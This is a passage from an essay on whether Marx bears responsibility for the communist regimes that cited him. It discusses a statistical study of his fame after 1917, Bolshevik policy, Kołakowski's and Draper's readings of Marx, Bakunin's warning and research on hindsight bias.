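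Someone who thinks effects matter more than intentions will say that the second book did more harm and calls for a stronger response, such as a new preface or a public rejection of the guerrillas. They need not blame its author. If Merleau-Ponty's idea of responsibility applies to authors at all, only the second author has to answer for the massacres, although both took the same risk. Kołakowski's essay supports the opposite conclusion, because the massacres cannot change what was right for the author to do when writing.

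Blaming the second author more than the first is hard to defend, though the second should probably feel something like the lorry driver's regret and now has more to do. The American philosopher Norvin Richards plausibly suggested in 1986 that we are still tempted to blame unlucky people more because results often reveal how careless someone was, so we treat them as evidence of fault. If a real book leads to a massacre, that is a good reason to look for warnings its author ignored. If the search finds none, the massacre adds nothing to the author's guilt.

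Luck can also hide fault. The French revolutionary Louis Auguste Blanqui, a contemporary of Marx, openly wanted a small band of conspirators to seize power and rule by dictatorship. No state ever ruled in his name, so hardly anyone asks what he was to blame for.

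## Did Marx's ideas make a difference to the regimes that cited him?

Unlike Blanqui, Marx had more than a dozen governments that claimed to follow him, and they printed his books by the million. But rulers also quote famous thinkers to justify what they have already decided to do. If the Bolsheviks would have acted much the same without Marx, he has little causal responsibility for what they did, whatever he intended.

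### Taking Marx out of history

The counterfactual test works well enough on the weedkiller recipe, because we can imagine the magazine without that one article and change nothing else. In Marx's case, it is less clear what to remove. If he had died as a student, nobody would have written *Capital*. If he had lived but never finished it, Engels would still have had many of Marx's ideas to spread. We could also leave Marx's life unchanged and imagine that the young Lenin preferred some other socialist. People who say that Marx did or didn't cause the Soviet Union seldom say which of these changes they have in mind, and the answer could easily depend on it.

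Somebody else might also have taken Marx's place. Johann Karl Rodbertus, a Prussian politician and economist, had a theory of surplus value so similar to Marx's that Engels had to defend him against a charge of plagiarism. Ferdinand Lassalle led a rival wing of the German workers' movement, and Mikhail Bakunin led the anarchists. In Russia, the populists put their hopes in the peasant village instead of the factory. Their heirs, the Socialist Revolutionaries, easily beat the Bolsheviks in the national election of November 1917.

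But another form of socialism might not have led to the same acts. Lassalle wanted reform under a constitutional monarchy, and Rodbertus worked for state socialism inside the Prussian assembly. If Russian radicals had followed either of them, they would have had much less reason to seize power by force.

Asking whether a dictatorship would have arisen without Marx can mislead when another thinker could have taken his place. If two people separately poison a well, each using enough to make a neighbour ill, the neighbour would have fallen ill even if one of them had not done it. It would still be absurd to clear them both. Similarly, Marx may have contributed to the dictatorship that happened even if Bakunin might have inspired one without him. It is more useful to ask how particular decisions would have gone if the people making them had believed something else.

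### How famous the Bolsheviks made Marx

Economists have tried to measure how famous Marx would be if the Bolsheviks had failed. In *The Mainstreaming of Marx*, Magness and Makovi (2023) argue that he was a fairly minor figure until 1917. They counted how often eleven journals mentioned him and four other writers before that year. The four included Herbert Spencer, the English philosopher who applied evolution to society, and Henry George, an American who wanted to tax land.

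| Journal (founded) | Marx | George | J. S. Mill | Spencer | Adam Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economic Journal (1891) | 64 | 33 | 44 | 32 | 299 |
| Political Science Quarterly (1886) | 53 | 70 | 63 | 47 | 165 |
| American Journal of Sociology (1895) | 26 | 15 | 29 | 90 | 59 |
| Quarterly Journal of Economics (1886) | 18 | 25 | 34 | 11 | 95 |
| Annals of the American Academy (1890) | 16 | 15 | 31 | 34 | 70 |
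| Journal of Political Economy (1892) | 10 | 12 | 25 | 5 | 59 |
| American Historical Review (1895) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Journal of Education (1875) | 4 | 18 | 39 | 138 | 24 |
| Publications of the Modern Language Association (1884) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Yale Law Journal (1891) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| American Journal of Psychology (1887) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 35 | 3 |
| Total | 198 | 195 | 284 | 407 | 805 |

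Marx has about as many total mentions as George and half as many as Spencer, but most of Spencer's lead comes from the education and sociology journals. Without those two, Spencer has 179 mentions and Marx has 168. In The Economic Journal, Marx is ahead of both Spencer and Mill. Economists evidently thought him worth arguing with, even if few agreed with him.

For their main test, Magness and Makovi used the Google Ngram Viewer, which tracks how often a phrase appears each year in a large collection of scanned books. They used a technique called synthetic control to estimate how often books would have mentioned Marx if his followers had never taken Russia. From a list of 225 other authors, a computer picked a weighted mixture whose mentions in English books had risen and fallen with Marx's between 1878 and 1916. It also tried to match him on traits such as language, date of publication and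 whether the author was a socialist. They then kept the weights fixed and followed the mixture after 1917. If Marx's mentions rose above the mixture's, they would attribute the gap to the revolution.

The synthetic Marx is 52% Lassalle, 28.8% Rodbertus, 12% Oscar Wilde (who wrote an essay on socialism) and 5.6% Abraham Lincoln, with traces of Pasteur, Lord Kelvin and the French anarchist Proudhon. Magness and Makovi compared mentions of the real and synthetic Marx from 1917 to 1932. They stopped there because the flight of Marxist scholars from the Nazis and then the Second World War would have confused the results. Mentions of the real Marx peaked in 1921, fell until 1923 and then rose almost continuously. By 1932 he was mentioned about three times as often as the synthetic Marx.

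To test whether this could be chance, they built a synthetic version of each of the other authors and measured how far the real one strayed from it after 1917. About nine of the 193 for whom the calculation worked strayed as far as Marx did, relative to how well the synthetic version had fitted before, which gives a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. When they repeated the analysis as if the revolution had happened in 1889, the effect disappeared.

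They think that without the 1917 revolution Marx would probably have shaped a specialised socialist literature, with more competition from other radicals. They say the results do not show that the revolution saved him from irrelevance, and they do not deny his earlier influence on radical movements outside Russia.

### Francis's objections

Francis (2024), in *Should We Quantify Karl Marx?*, replied that Marx was already well known in the decade before 1917. He cited back issues of the journal that published the study and searches for Marx's name in JSTOR, a database of academic journals. He also argued that no combination of other authors can stand in for Marx, and pointed out that counting a name in books measures fame more than intellectual influence.

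*In Defense of Synthetic Karl Marx* (Magness and Makovi 2024) found that Francis had counted some articles more than once. JSTOR lists certain journals under several disciplines, so an article in a political science journal could also count towards economics and sociology. All six mentions that Francis found in sociology before July 1895 came from a political science journal, because JSTOR had no sociology journals that old.

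In *From Synthetic Marx to Synthetic Kafka*, Francis (2025) maintained that synthetic control was the wrong tool for finding out whether Marx was well known before 1917. He said that a simpler look at the Google data supports the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who thought Marx was. He also objected that Lincoln distorted the mixture because books mentioned him far more often than the socialists in it. When Francis ran the test on the novelist Thomas Mann, Mann seemed to have benefited from the Russian Revolution as well.

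Magness and Makovi (2025), in *Synthetic Karl Marx and His Clumsy Critic*, had an easy answer on Mann. His mentions stayed flat for seven years after the revolution and rose sharply around 1924, when he published *The Magic Mountain*. On Lincoln, they pointed to an earlier test in which the effect held up after excluding every author whose mentions before 1917 were less than half or more than twice Marx's. The effect also held up in newer Google data, with a p-value of 0.016. It was weaker in German newspapers, where the p-value was 0.18 and the result could easily have been chance. The German result is awkward for their argument because Germany had the largest Marxist party in the world.

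Magness and Makovi have the stronger case on whether mentions of Marx jumped after 1917, since Francis's own analysis of the Google data shows a break in 1918. But Francis seems right that the test cannot show that Marx was obscure beforehand. Magness and Makovi themselves say that their data can measure changes but not absolute levels, so they rely on the recollections of Schumpeter, Bertrand Russell and others as evidence of his obscurity. English books may also be a poor place to look, since even Berlin thought that by 1875 Marx had become notorious abroad but was still little known in England. Mentions of him in those books had already risen before 1917. Pietrini (2025), in *The Dissemination of Marx in England*, used synthetic control on the years up to 1900 and dated the breakthrough to 1886, when a socialist magazine was serialising *Capital* and a riot in London had frightened the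 middle classes.

The claim that Marx owes his stature to luck instead of merit goes further. *Marx's Fame* (Durlauf, Gauthier and Parent, 2025) concludes that this claim is unproven because the same data fit the opposite view equally well. Perhaps the 1917 revolution led people to read *Capital*, and they kept citing it because they found it useful. The economist Branko Milanovic, in *Die Karl Marx Frage*, accepts that Marx would be a much smaller figure without the revolution, but points out that the financial crisis also raised the stature of Hyman Minsky, an economist who had written about unstable banks.

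Magness and Makovi measured how much the Bolsheviks added to Marx's fame, so their results don't show how much he influenced the Bolsheviks. They nevertheless conclude that his fame is so bound up with the Soviet state that people cannot dismiss Soviet communism as an aberration from his doctrine. John Ganz, in his newsletter Unpopular Front, calls this a political attack disguised as social science. That is unkind, but the inference does fail. A murderer who leaves a copy of a novel at the scene may make the novelist famous, but we would still have to find out whether the novel had anything to do with the murder.

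### What the Bolsheviks took from Marx

English books are a poor guide to Marx's influence in Russia, where *Capital* came out in 1872, fifteen years before the English translation. The tsar's censors let it through because they thought few people would read it and fewer would understand it. By the 1890s Marxism was very fashionable among radical students. The future Bolshevik leaders learned it in secret study circles, in prison and in exile, and argued over its details for twenty years before they took power. People who only wanted power would probably not have spent so long studying and debating a theory.

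The Bolsheviks' Marxist training shows most clearly in how they saw the peasants. The populists thought of the village as a community with common interests. In *The Development of Capitalism in Russia* (1899), Lenin used Marx's categories and extensive local statistics to argue that the village was splitting into rich farmers who hired labour and poor ones who sold it. Once in power, his party acted on that view. In June 1918 it set up committees of poor peasants to help take grain from their richer neighbours, whom it called kulaks. In December 1929 Stalin told a conference of Marxist agricultural experts that the state would now eliminate the kulaks as a class, and over the next two years the state deported about 1.8 million people.

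Another government short of grain might well have seized it. The Socialist Revolutionaries, who thought of the peasants as one people, would have been much less likely to divide every village into classes and deport one of them. The economist Alexander Chayanov, whom the police arrested in 1930, had a rival explanation, that some households farmed more land because they had more mouths to feed and more hands to work. Officials who believed him would have had no reason to treat these households as a class to eliminate.

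The Bolsheviks also defended one-party rule in Marxist terms, whether or not Marx meant those terms that way. After they lost the 1917 election for the Constituent Assembly, they let it meet for a single day in January 1918 and then closed it. Lenin argued that the soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers, were a higher form of democracy than a parliament, and that the dictatorship of the proletariat was rule "unrestricted by any laws".

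Stephen Kotkin, who worked in the Soviet archives, has stressed that the leaders talked in private much as they did in public. This is evidence against sceptics who say the regime's Marxism was a cover, because people who go on using an ideology with nobody to impress probably believe it. And a belief can affect what people do even when it also suits them.

### War, tsarism and Lenin

Marx had less to do with how the Bolsheviks came to power. The First World War had wrecked Russia's army and food supply, and the monarchy had already fallen when Germany let Lenin cross its territory by train, hoping he would take Russia out of the war. Magness and Makovi attribute the Bolsheviks' success to military and political events, including their opponents' mistakes and a fair amount of luck. Schumpeter called the Bolshevik conquest of Russia "nothing but a fluke". But luck doesn't explain what the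 Bolsheviks did once they were in power.

Some Bolshevik policies also came from the First World War. The tsar's ministers assigned grain quotas to the provinces in late 1916, and the liberal government that replaced them declared a state monopoly on grain in March 1917, so the Bolsheviks inherited the idea that the state could claim the harvest. Lenin looked to wartime Germany for an example of a planned economy, and in 1918 he told his party to learn from it.

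The Bolsheviks also ruled a country with almost no experience of legal opposition. The tsars had used secret police, censorship and exile to Siberia, and had required peasants to carry internal passports. The Soviet government brought the passports back in 1932 but denied them to most collective farmers, who could not easily leave the land without them. Peasants joked that the Communist Party's initials, VKP, stood for the Russian words for "second serfdom".

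Lenin's theory of the party was another influence. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), he argued that workers left to themselves would get no further than trade unions, and that a disciplined organisation of professional revolutionaries had to bring socialism to them. He owed some of this to the Russian conspirators who had killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881. His elder brother was hanged for joining a later plot of the same kind. But Lenin also quoted Karl Kautsky, the leading German Marxist, for the claim that socialist ideas come to the workers from outside, so the theory's origins weren't purely Russian.

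A party that believed in all this was already prepared to rule without majority support, which seems to explain the closing of the Constituent Assembly better than *Capital* does. The Bolsheviks also dropped Marxist policy when it threatened their hold on power. In 1917 they took over the Socialist Revolutionaries' land programme to win the peasants, and in 1921 they allowed private trade again after strikes and revolts. Yet they treated both as retreats, and in 1929 Stalin resumed the attack on private farming and trade, doing enormous damage to farming. A ruler who cared only about staying in power had safer options, including the slower policy Bukharin recommended.

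### The German Social Democrats

If Marx's books led naturally to terror, they should have done so in Germany too. The Social Democratic Party adopted an openly Marxist programme at Erfurt in 1891, with Kautsky writing the theoretical part, and by 1912 it was the largest party in the German parliament. When the monarchy collapsed in November 1918, the party's leaders took over the government of a defeated and hungry country. They had roughly the opportunity that Lenin had, and they held an election. They did not win the majority they had hoped for, so they formed a coalition with two non-socialist parties and helped to write a democratic constitution. They also called in right-wing volunteer troops against a communist rising in Berlin, and the troops murdered its leaders, Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht, who were also Marxists.

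There is some reason to doubt how Marxist the party was. According to the historian Eric Hobsbawm, it printed only two or three thousand copies of the *Communist Manifesto* a year for hundreds of thousands of members. Schumpeter said its leaders worshipped Marx at a safe distance and reasoned about economics like everyone else. But Eduard Bernstein, who did most to justify the party's moderation, had been a friend of Engels in London and knew the doctrine as well as anybody. In 1899 he argued that capitalism was not heading for collapse, that the number of property owners was growing and that workers with votes could win socialism gradually. Party congresses condemned this "revisionism", but the party went on behaving much as Bernstein advised.

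Hobsbawm, whom Pietrini quotes, wrote that where capitalism was stable or growing, social democracy was not revolutionary, whether or not it was officially Marxist. German workers had unions, a press and seats in parliament to lose, while Russian workers had very little. On that account, whether Marxists became revolutionaries depended more on their circumstances than on Marx's books.

Russia's own Marxists disagreed too. The Mensheviks, who split from Lenin in 1903, had read the same books and faced the same police, but concluded that Russia first needed a long period of capitalism and democracy. From 1918 to 1921 they governed independent Georgia, another part of the collapsed empire. They held and won a free election and gave land to the peasants. They treated rebellious minorities harshly, but they let other parties exist until the Red Army invaded.

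So reading Marx was not enough to produce a Stalin, even in the ruins of the Russian empire. His ideas could still have made a difference where other conditions favoured dictatorship. To find out what they added, we also need to look at countries that had those conditions but were not influenced by Marx. Turkey and Portugal became one-party states between the wars without his influence, which suggests that Russia could have had a dictatorship anyway. But almost every government that forced farmers into collectives called itself Marxist. The nearest exception is Tanzania in the 1970s, where Julius Nyerere, who rejected class struggle, moved millions of peasants into planned villages, often by force.

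The similarity among so many regimes that cited Marx is the best evidence that his ideas mattered, but it is weaker than the number of countries makes it look. Most of these governments copied the Soviet Union, and several had Soviet troops on their soil at the time. Mao wrote in 1949 that the salvoes of the October Revolution had brought Marxism-Leninism to China. When Moscow gave Poland's communists more room in 1956, they let most peasants take their land back, although they kept teaching Marx in every university.

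## Did the regimes follow Marx, and was he warned?

Marx's categories seem to have helped the Bolsheviks decide which peasants to deport, but that does not show that his writings supported deporting anyone. It is hard to check whether they did, because he wrote for forty years, changed his mind about Russia and left some of his most relevant writing in unpublished notebooks. His defenders tend to quote the notebooks and his critics the pamphlets. Both are evidence of what he thought, but only the published works could guide or restrain his followers.

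### Force and one-party rule

Marx and Engels end *The Communist Manifesto* by declaring that communists can achieve their aims "only by the forcible overthrow of all existing social conditions". In November 1848, after the Austrian army had crushed a rising in Vienna, Marx wrote in his newspaper that only "revolutionary terror" could cut short the death agonies of the old society. By 1872 he was more selective, saying in Amsterdam that workers in America, Britain and perhaps the Netherlands might win power peacefully, but that in most of continental Europe they would need force. He still approved of assassination under a tyranny. In *Vem bär skulden?* ("Who Is to Blame?"), the Swedish sociologist Per Månson quotes Marx's praise for the group that killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881, whose members Marx thought heroic and realistic.

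Marx also excused killings by supporters of the Paris Commune, the revolutionary council that governed the city for two months in 1871. After they shot the archbishop of Paris and other hostages, he wrote in *The Civil War in France* that the real murderer was Adolphe Thiers, the head of the French government, who had refused to exchange prisoners.

Anyone who wants permission to seize power by force, or to terrorise opponents in a civil war, can find it in these passages. But the passages all concern enemies who hold power or are fighting to get it back. In 1937 and 1938, long after the Russian civil war, the Soviet secret police shot about 680,000 people, many of them to fill quotas Moscow had set for each region. Stalin defended repression with his own thesis that the class struggle grows sharper as socialism advances. Marx took the opposite view in *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and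 Anarchy*, his 1874–75 notes on a book by the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin, where he wrote that the workers' rule over other classes can last only until they have destroyed the economic basis of class society.

Marx never called for one party to rule alone. He and Engels wrote in the *Manifesto* that communists "do not form a separate party opposed to the other working-class parties", and that workers would come to power by winning "the battle of democracy". His fullest description of workers in government is his account of the Paris Commune. He praised it for choosing its councillors by universal suffrage, letting voters recall them at short notice and paying its officials workmen's wages. Followers of Blanqui and Proudhon sat on the council, where Marx had only a few supporters. The Bolsheviks had shut down every rival party by the early 1920s, and in 1921 they banned organised factions within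 their own party.

Two passages are more useful to the Bolsheviks. Marx and Engels claim that communists understand the workers' "line of march" better than most workers do, which a party could easily turn into a reason for overruling them. Marx also defended the Commune for closing hostile newspapers, arguing that Paris was at war and its enemies were doing the same. Lenin's government closed opposition papers within days of taking power and promised to lift the restrictions once conditions were normal, but it never did.

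### Property and the state

The regimes' strongest claim to have followed Marx is on private property. In the *Manifesto*, he and Engels summed up communism as the abolition of private property and listed ten measures for the first stage of a revolution. These included ending private ownership of land, giving a state bank a monopoly of credit, and setting up "industrial armies, especially for agriculture". The Bolsheviks nationalised land, banks and industry, and it is hard to see how that distorted the *Manifesto*.

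Marx and Engels later backed away from the ten measures. In their 1872 preface to the *Manifesto of the Communist Party*, they put no special stress on the list and said that they would now word it very differently. On small farmers, they had written that there was no need to abolish the small peasant's property, because industry was already destroying it. In his notes on Bakunin, Marx wrote that a workers' government must directly improve the peasant's condition, so that he would come to collective ownership "economically of his own accord". He warned against antagonising peasants by, for example, proclaiming the abolition of their property. Stalin's collectivisation was close to the opposite of this advice.

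Marx gave even more thought to the Russian village. In 1881 Vera Zasulich, a Russian revolutionary in exile, asked him whether the peasant commune, which periodically shared out its land among households, could develop into socialism or was doomed to disappear. Some Russians who called themselves Marxists said it was doomed and cited Marx as their authority. Månson describes how hard Marx found it to reply; four drafts survive. In the first, Marx wrote that these Russian "Marxists" were completely unknown to him. In the short letter he finally sent, he restricted the "historical inevitability" described in *Capital* to Western Europe. He added that the commune could become the starting point for Russia's social renewal if it were first freed from the pressures that were destroying it.

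The letter does not support Stalin, whose government abolished the communes in collectivised districts in 1930. But Zasulich and her friends, who soon founded the first Russian Marxist organisation, never published it, and it came out only in 1924, the year Lenin died. Russian Marxists did have the 1882 preface to the *Manifesto*, in which Marx and Engels said the commune might serve as a starting point for communism if a Russian revolution set off workers' revolutions in the West. Few Russian Marxists took up the idea.

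Marx said least about the state after the revolution. In his *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his 1875 comments on a draft programme for the German workers' party, he wrote that the state in the transition to communism can only be "the revolutionary dictatorship of the proletariat". He also defined freedom there as turning the state from an organ above society into one completely subordinate to it. Engels later wrote that the state would wither away.

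Stalin announced in 1936 that the Soviet Union had no exploiting classes left. By Marx's reasoning, its coercive state should then have had nothing left to do, but the worst year of executions followed. Stalin had already told a party congress in 1930 that the way to prepare for the withering away of the state was to build the strongest state in history. He admitted that this was contradictory but said it was faithful to Marx's dialectics. He may well have believed that, though his sincerity would not show that he read Marx correctly. According to Månson, a historian who examined 390 books in which Stalin had made notes concluded that he always considered himself a Marxist, and in 1950 and 1951 he was still marking passages on the dictatorship of the proletariat.

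### "I am not a Marxist"

People who think the regimes betrayed Marx often quote his remark "I am not a Marxist", which we know only from Engels. In his *Letter to Eduard Bernstein, November 2-3, 1882*, Engels wrote that what passed for Marxism in France was so peculiar that Marx had once told Paul Lafargue, his French son-in-law, that he himself was certainly no Marxist.

Engels told the story twice more in August 1890, seven years after Marx's death. In a letter to the young German economist Conrad Schmidt, included in *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1890*, he used it against people who treated the materialist view of history as "an excuse for not studying history". In his *Letter to Paul Lafargue, August 27, 1890*, he used it against the students and writers who had flooded into the German party and expected to be its officers. Engels thought Marx would have repeated the poet Heine's complaint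 about his own imitators, that he had sown dragons and reaped fleas.

The original quarrel was about reforms. In 1880 Marx and Jules Guesde, the leader of the French workers' party, drew up a programme for the party that included some demands a capitalist government might grant. Guesde expected the government to refuse them and wanted to use them as "bait" to draw workers away from the liberal Radicals. Marx thought the reforms were worth winning. He accused Guesde and Lafargue of "revolutionary phrase-mongering" and made his remark.

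So Marx was complaining that some of his followers despised peaceful reform, which fits what he had said in Amsterdam. He was not rejecting dictatorship, and nobody had yet set one up in his name. But the remark shows that he thought his followers could misunderstand him. The French scholar Rubel, in *Marx Myths and Legends*, goes further and tries to separate Marx's social theory from what he calls Marxist mythology, for which he largely blames Engels. Rubel wrote the essay for a conference, but the organisers left it out of the published papers.

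### Kołakowski on perfect unity

In "Marxist Roots of Stalinism", an essay in a 1977 collection on Stalinism, Leszek Kołakowski argues that quoting Marx's good intentions cannot settle whether the regimes followed him. He sets aside what Marx would have said about the Soviet Union, because philosophers can be wrong about what their own ideas imply. Even if Marx came back from the dead, his opinion would be only one among many.

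Kołakowski accepts as obvious that Marxist theory did not cause Stalinism by itself, since no society comes from an ideology alone. He also accepts that Marx held values that conflict with Stalinism and never wrote anything from which one-party despotism directly follows. He then asks whether Stalinist ideology was a legitimate reading of Marx's philosophy of history, even if others were possible, and whether any attempt to put the basic values of Marxist socialism into practice would probably produce something like Stalinism. He answers yes to both, but points out that someone could accept the first claim without the second.

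Kołakowski's case for the milder claim starts with Marx's belief that the working class, because of its role in history, sees society more truly than other classes do. On Lenin's theory, the party holds this understanding on the workers' behalf, so it knows what they really want even when they say otherwise. Once one man speaks for the party, his decisions count as the truth. Kołakowski writes this as a chain of equations in which truth equals proletarian consciousness, which equals Marxism, which equals the party's ideology, which equals the leader's decision. He finds nothing un-Marxist in it, although he accepts that Lenin supplied the theory of the party.

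The argument for the stronger claim is about unity. Marx thought that people in a capitalist society need laws, parliaments and individual rights because private property makes their interests clash. Without private property, they would no longer need these things. If people still disagree after the state has taken over the factories, then on this theory their disagreement can only be a leftover from the old society, and the party may remove it. If they won't work out of enthusiasm for communism once wage labour has gone, the party has to force them. Kołakowski concludes that a government can make a society perfectly united only by despotism, and that even then it suppresses the conflicts without ending them. In a passage from his history *Main Currents of Marxism*, which appears in Religion & Liberty Online's *Perfect Equality and Extreme Despotism*, he says that communism realised Marx's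 ideal of unity "in the only way feasible in an industrial society".

A reviewer of that history in The New York Review of Books in 1980 found a gap in the argument. Kołakowski's Marx is a German philosopher who dreams of humanity made whole, much as the Hungarian Marxist György Lukács understood him. But Kołakowski himself shows that Kautsky, Plekhanov and Lenin read Marx as an economist and social scientist. If they did not share the dream, it is hard to see how the dream led them to despotism. Kołakowski could reply that Lenin did not need the philosophy to believe that conflict would end with private property, because he could find that claim in the *Manifesto*.

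It is also unclear how much unity Marx wanted. He and Engels wrote that in communist society "the free development of each" would be the condition for the free development of all, which suggests they did not imagine a society without disagreement. In his notes on Bakunin, Marx assumed there would be elections. But he also predicted that once classes had gone, sharing out public tasks would become routine and involve no domination. Someone who believes that will see no need for an opposition party or for courts that can overrule the government. Kołakowski seems to have found a real weakness here, even if Marx did not want perfect unity.

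The weakness does not make Marx an advocate of despotism. The argument assumes that only coercion can produce unity, and Marx believed that unity would come by itself. On the implication view, the despotism is therefore closer to an imported use than an implied one. But if people unite only when coerced, Marx was wrong about something very important, and whether he was to blame depends on what he could have known.

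### Walicki on freedom

The Polish historian of ideas Andrzej Walicki begins with freedom instead of unity. In *Marxism and the Leap to the Kingdom of Freedom* (1995), he argues that Marx saw freedom mainly as conscious, rational control over economic and social forces. Liberals think people are free when others leave them alone, but Marx thought a merchant whom nobody interferes with is still unfree if a slump he cannot predict or prevent can ruin him. Marx wrote in the third volume of *Capital* that freedom in production means that the associated producers regulate it rationally, "instead of being ruled by it as by the blind forces of Nature".

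If that is freedom, then replacing the market with a plan makes people freer by definition, and buying and selling as one pleases is a kind of servitude. Marx knew how this sounded to his opponents, and in the first volume of *Capital* he mocked factory owners whose worst objection to planning the whole economy was that it would turn society into "one immense factory". Lenin accepted the comparison, writing in *The State and Revolution* (1917) that the whole of society would become a single office and a single factory.

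Marx's supporters can answer that he wanted the producers themselves to be in control, and that he thought the point of planning was to shorten the working day and give people time of their own. But millions of people cannot draw up a plan together, so somebody has to do it for them, and Marx's definition of freedom gives everybody else no reason to object. Walicki's argument therefore helps explain why communists could abolish private trade and believe they were liberating people. It explains less about mass killing, since communist Poland in the 1970s had a planned economy without mass terror.

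### Marković and Draper

Mihailo Marković, a Yugoslav philosopher who lost his university post for criticising the government from the left, answered Kołakowski in "Stalinism and Marxism", an essay in the same 1977 collection. He accepted that Stalinism had some roots in Marxism, because Stalin gave crude answers to puzzles Marx had left. But he argued that Stalinism and Marxism differ on the aims of a revolution, the conditions that make one possible, and what it means to overcome capitalism.

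Marx's texts support Marković on conditions. In his notes on Bakunin, Marx wrote that a radical social revolution is possible only where industrial workers make up at least a significant part of the people. They made up a few per cent of Russia's population in 1917. The regimes' aims also differed from Marx's. Marx thought a revolution should free workers from labour that someone else controlled and profited from, but Stalin tied Soviet workers to their jobs in 1940 and made leaving without permission a crime. Marković's case is weaker on overcoming capitalism. Marx thought communists would inherit and build on what capitalist society had achieved, and it is natural to count elections and a free press among those achievements, but he was often scornful about them.

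The phrase "dictatorship of the proletariat" has damaged Marx's reputation more than any other. Hal Draper, an American socialist, spent years tracing its use. In *The "Dictatorship of the Proletariat" from Marx to Lenin* (1987) and an earlier, longer volume, he found only about a dozen places where Marx or Engels used it. He argued that in the mid-nineteenth century "dictatorship" did not yet mean the opposite of democracy. The word still recalled the emergency office of the Roman republic, and conservatives used it for the power of elected assemblies they disliked. Draper read Marx as meaning only that the working class, which Marx expected to be the majority, would hold power as the capitalists did in Marx's time.

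Draper also noticed that Marx tended to use the phrase "dictatorship of the proletariat" when he was dealing with followers of Blanqui. By speaking of the dictatorship of a class, Marx was correcting them. Engels wrote in 1874 that Blanqui's plan meant dictatorship by the few who had made the revolution, not by the whole class. In 1891 he pointed to the Paris Commune, whose members were elected, as an example of the dictatorship of the proletariat.

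Kołakowski replies that Marx never explained the phrase in this way, so Lenin made no obvious mistake in taking "dictatorship" in its ordinary sense, as rule based on force and bound by no laws. Kołakowski is right that Marx left the phrase undefined. But Lenin quoted Engels's account of the Commune at length in *The State and Revolution*, a few months before taking power. He had good evidence of what the phrase meant, but he soon governed differently.

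Draper's reading is harder to defend where workers were not a majority. Marx acknowledged in his notes on Bakunin that peasants were a more or less considerable majority in every state in continental western Europe, and that they could bring down any workers' revolution. Working-class rule in those countries could be majority rule only with the peasants' support, which is why he insisted on winning them over. A government that kept the dictatorship after losing the peasants would have been a minority government by Marx's own account, and he never said that it should then step down.

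### Bakunin's warning

In 1872 Bakunin's opponents, led by Marx, expelled him from the International Working Men's Association, the workers' organisation the two men had fought over. Bakunin published *Statism and Anarchy* the following year. Marx, who had taught himself Russian, copied out long extracts and wrote comments between them, so he must have understood what Bakunin was predicting.

Bakunin asks whom the proletariat will rule over if it becomes the ruling class. Marx replies that it will rule over the capitalists and other old classes for as long as they go on fighting, and that it will have to use force. This is a direct answer, but it leaves the new government to decide who is still fighting. Bakunin suggests that the peasants will be ruled. Marx replies that a workers' government must improve the peasants' lives and not antagonise them, but he doesn't explain here how anyone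 could hold the government to that.

Bakunin asks whether the whole proletariat will stand at the head of the government. Marx answers by asking whether a whole trade union sits on its executive committee. But when Bakunin asks whether all forty million Germans will be members of the government, Marx writes "Certainly!", because the system will start with self-governing communities. These replies do not fit together well. If a committee runs the union, most members are not governing it, and Bakunin was asking what would protect them from the committee.

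Bakunin expects the Marxists to say that the people will elect their rulers, and he calls this a lie that hides the despotism of a minority. Marx calls him an ass and replies that the character of an election depends on the economic relations among the voters, and that once there are no classes, officials will have no power to dominate anyone. Most of Marx's case rests on this assertion about the future, which Bakunin had denied.

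Bakunin then makes the prediction that people remember, that former workers will "cease to be workers" as soon as they become rulers. They will look down on ordinary workers from the heights of the state and represent only themselves. Anyone who doubts this, he says, knows nothing of human nature. Marx retorts that they will cease to be workers no more than a factory owner ceases to be a capitalist when he joins the town council. The comparison is poor because the councillor still owns his factory, while a worker who becomes a minister has left the workshop. Marx does not mention the better answer in his own pamphlet of three years earlier, where he praised the Commune for paying officials a workman's wage and letting voters dismiss them.

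Marx tells Bakunin that considering the position of a manager in a workers' co-operative factory would put an end to these fantasies about domination. But the members of a co-operative can dismiss their manager or find another job. A government that owns all the factories and commands the police is much harder to dismiss or escape. István Mészáros, a later Hungarian Marxist, argues in *Political Power and Dissent in Post-Revolutionary Societies* that it would be "mere sophistry" to claim that such a government does not hold real political power, since everyone can see the conflicts it has to suppress.

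Bakunin also warns that government by "learned" socialists would be the despotism of a new aristocracy of real or supposed scholars. Marx objects that he used the term "scientific socialism" only in contrast to utopian socialism, which corrects Bakunin's wording but doesn't answer his warning. That warning is close to Kołakowski's point about a party that claims to know the truth on the workers' behalf.

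Bakunin wrote that the Marxists console themselves with the thought that the dictatorship will be brief. Marx replied "Non, mon cher!" and said that it would last until the economic basis of classes had gone, when the workers would discard the methods they had used. But Bakunin had also argued that no dictatorship can have any aim except to "perpetuate itself", and Marx answered this only with a jibe about the liberty of the "permanent citoyen Bakunin".

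Marx copied out one of Bakunin's passages without commenting on it. In it, Bakunin predicts that the revolutionary leaders will found a single state bank, take control of all industry and farming, and divide the people into an industrial army and an agricultural army. State engineers will command both armies and become a new privileged class. Bakunin was building on the *Manifesto*'s own list of measures, and this part of his prediction comes closest to the Soviet economy of the 1930s.

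### What Marx could have foreseen

Bakunin's warning looks prophetic to people who know about Stalin, and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff has shown why they should be careful. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), he gave people a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814 and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. He did not tell one group the result, and he told each of the other groups that a different outcome had happened. The table gives the average estimates.

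| Outcome | Estimate by people who did not know the result | Estimate by people told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

People thought an outcome had been much more likely once they believed it had happened, even when the outcome Fischhoff had told them was false. They also changed their minds about which facts in the story mattered. In further experiments, he asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they or other people would have without knowing it. They still overestimated how much anyone could have foreseen.

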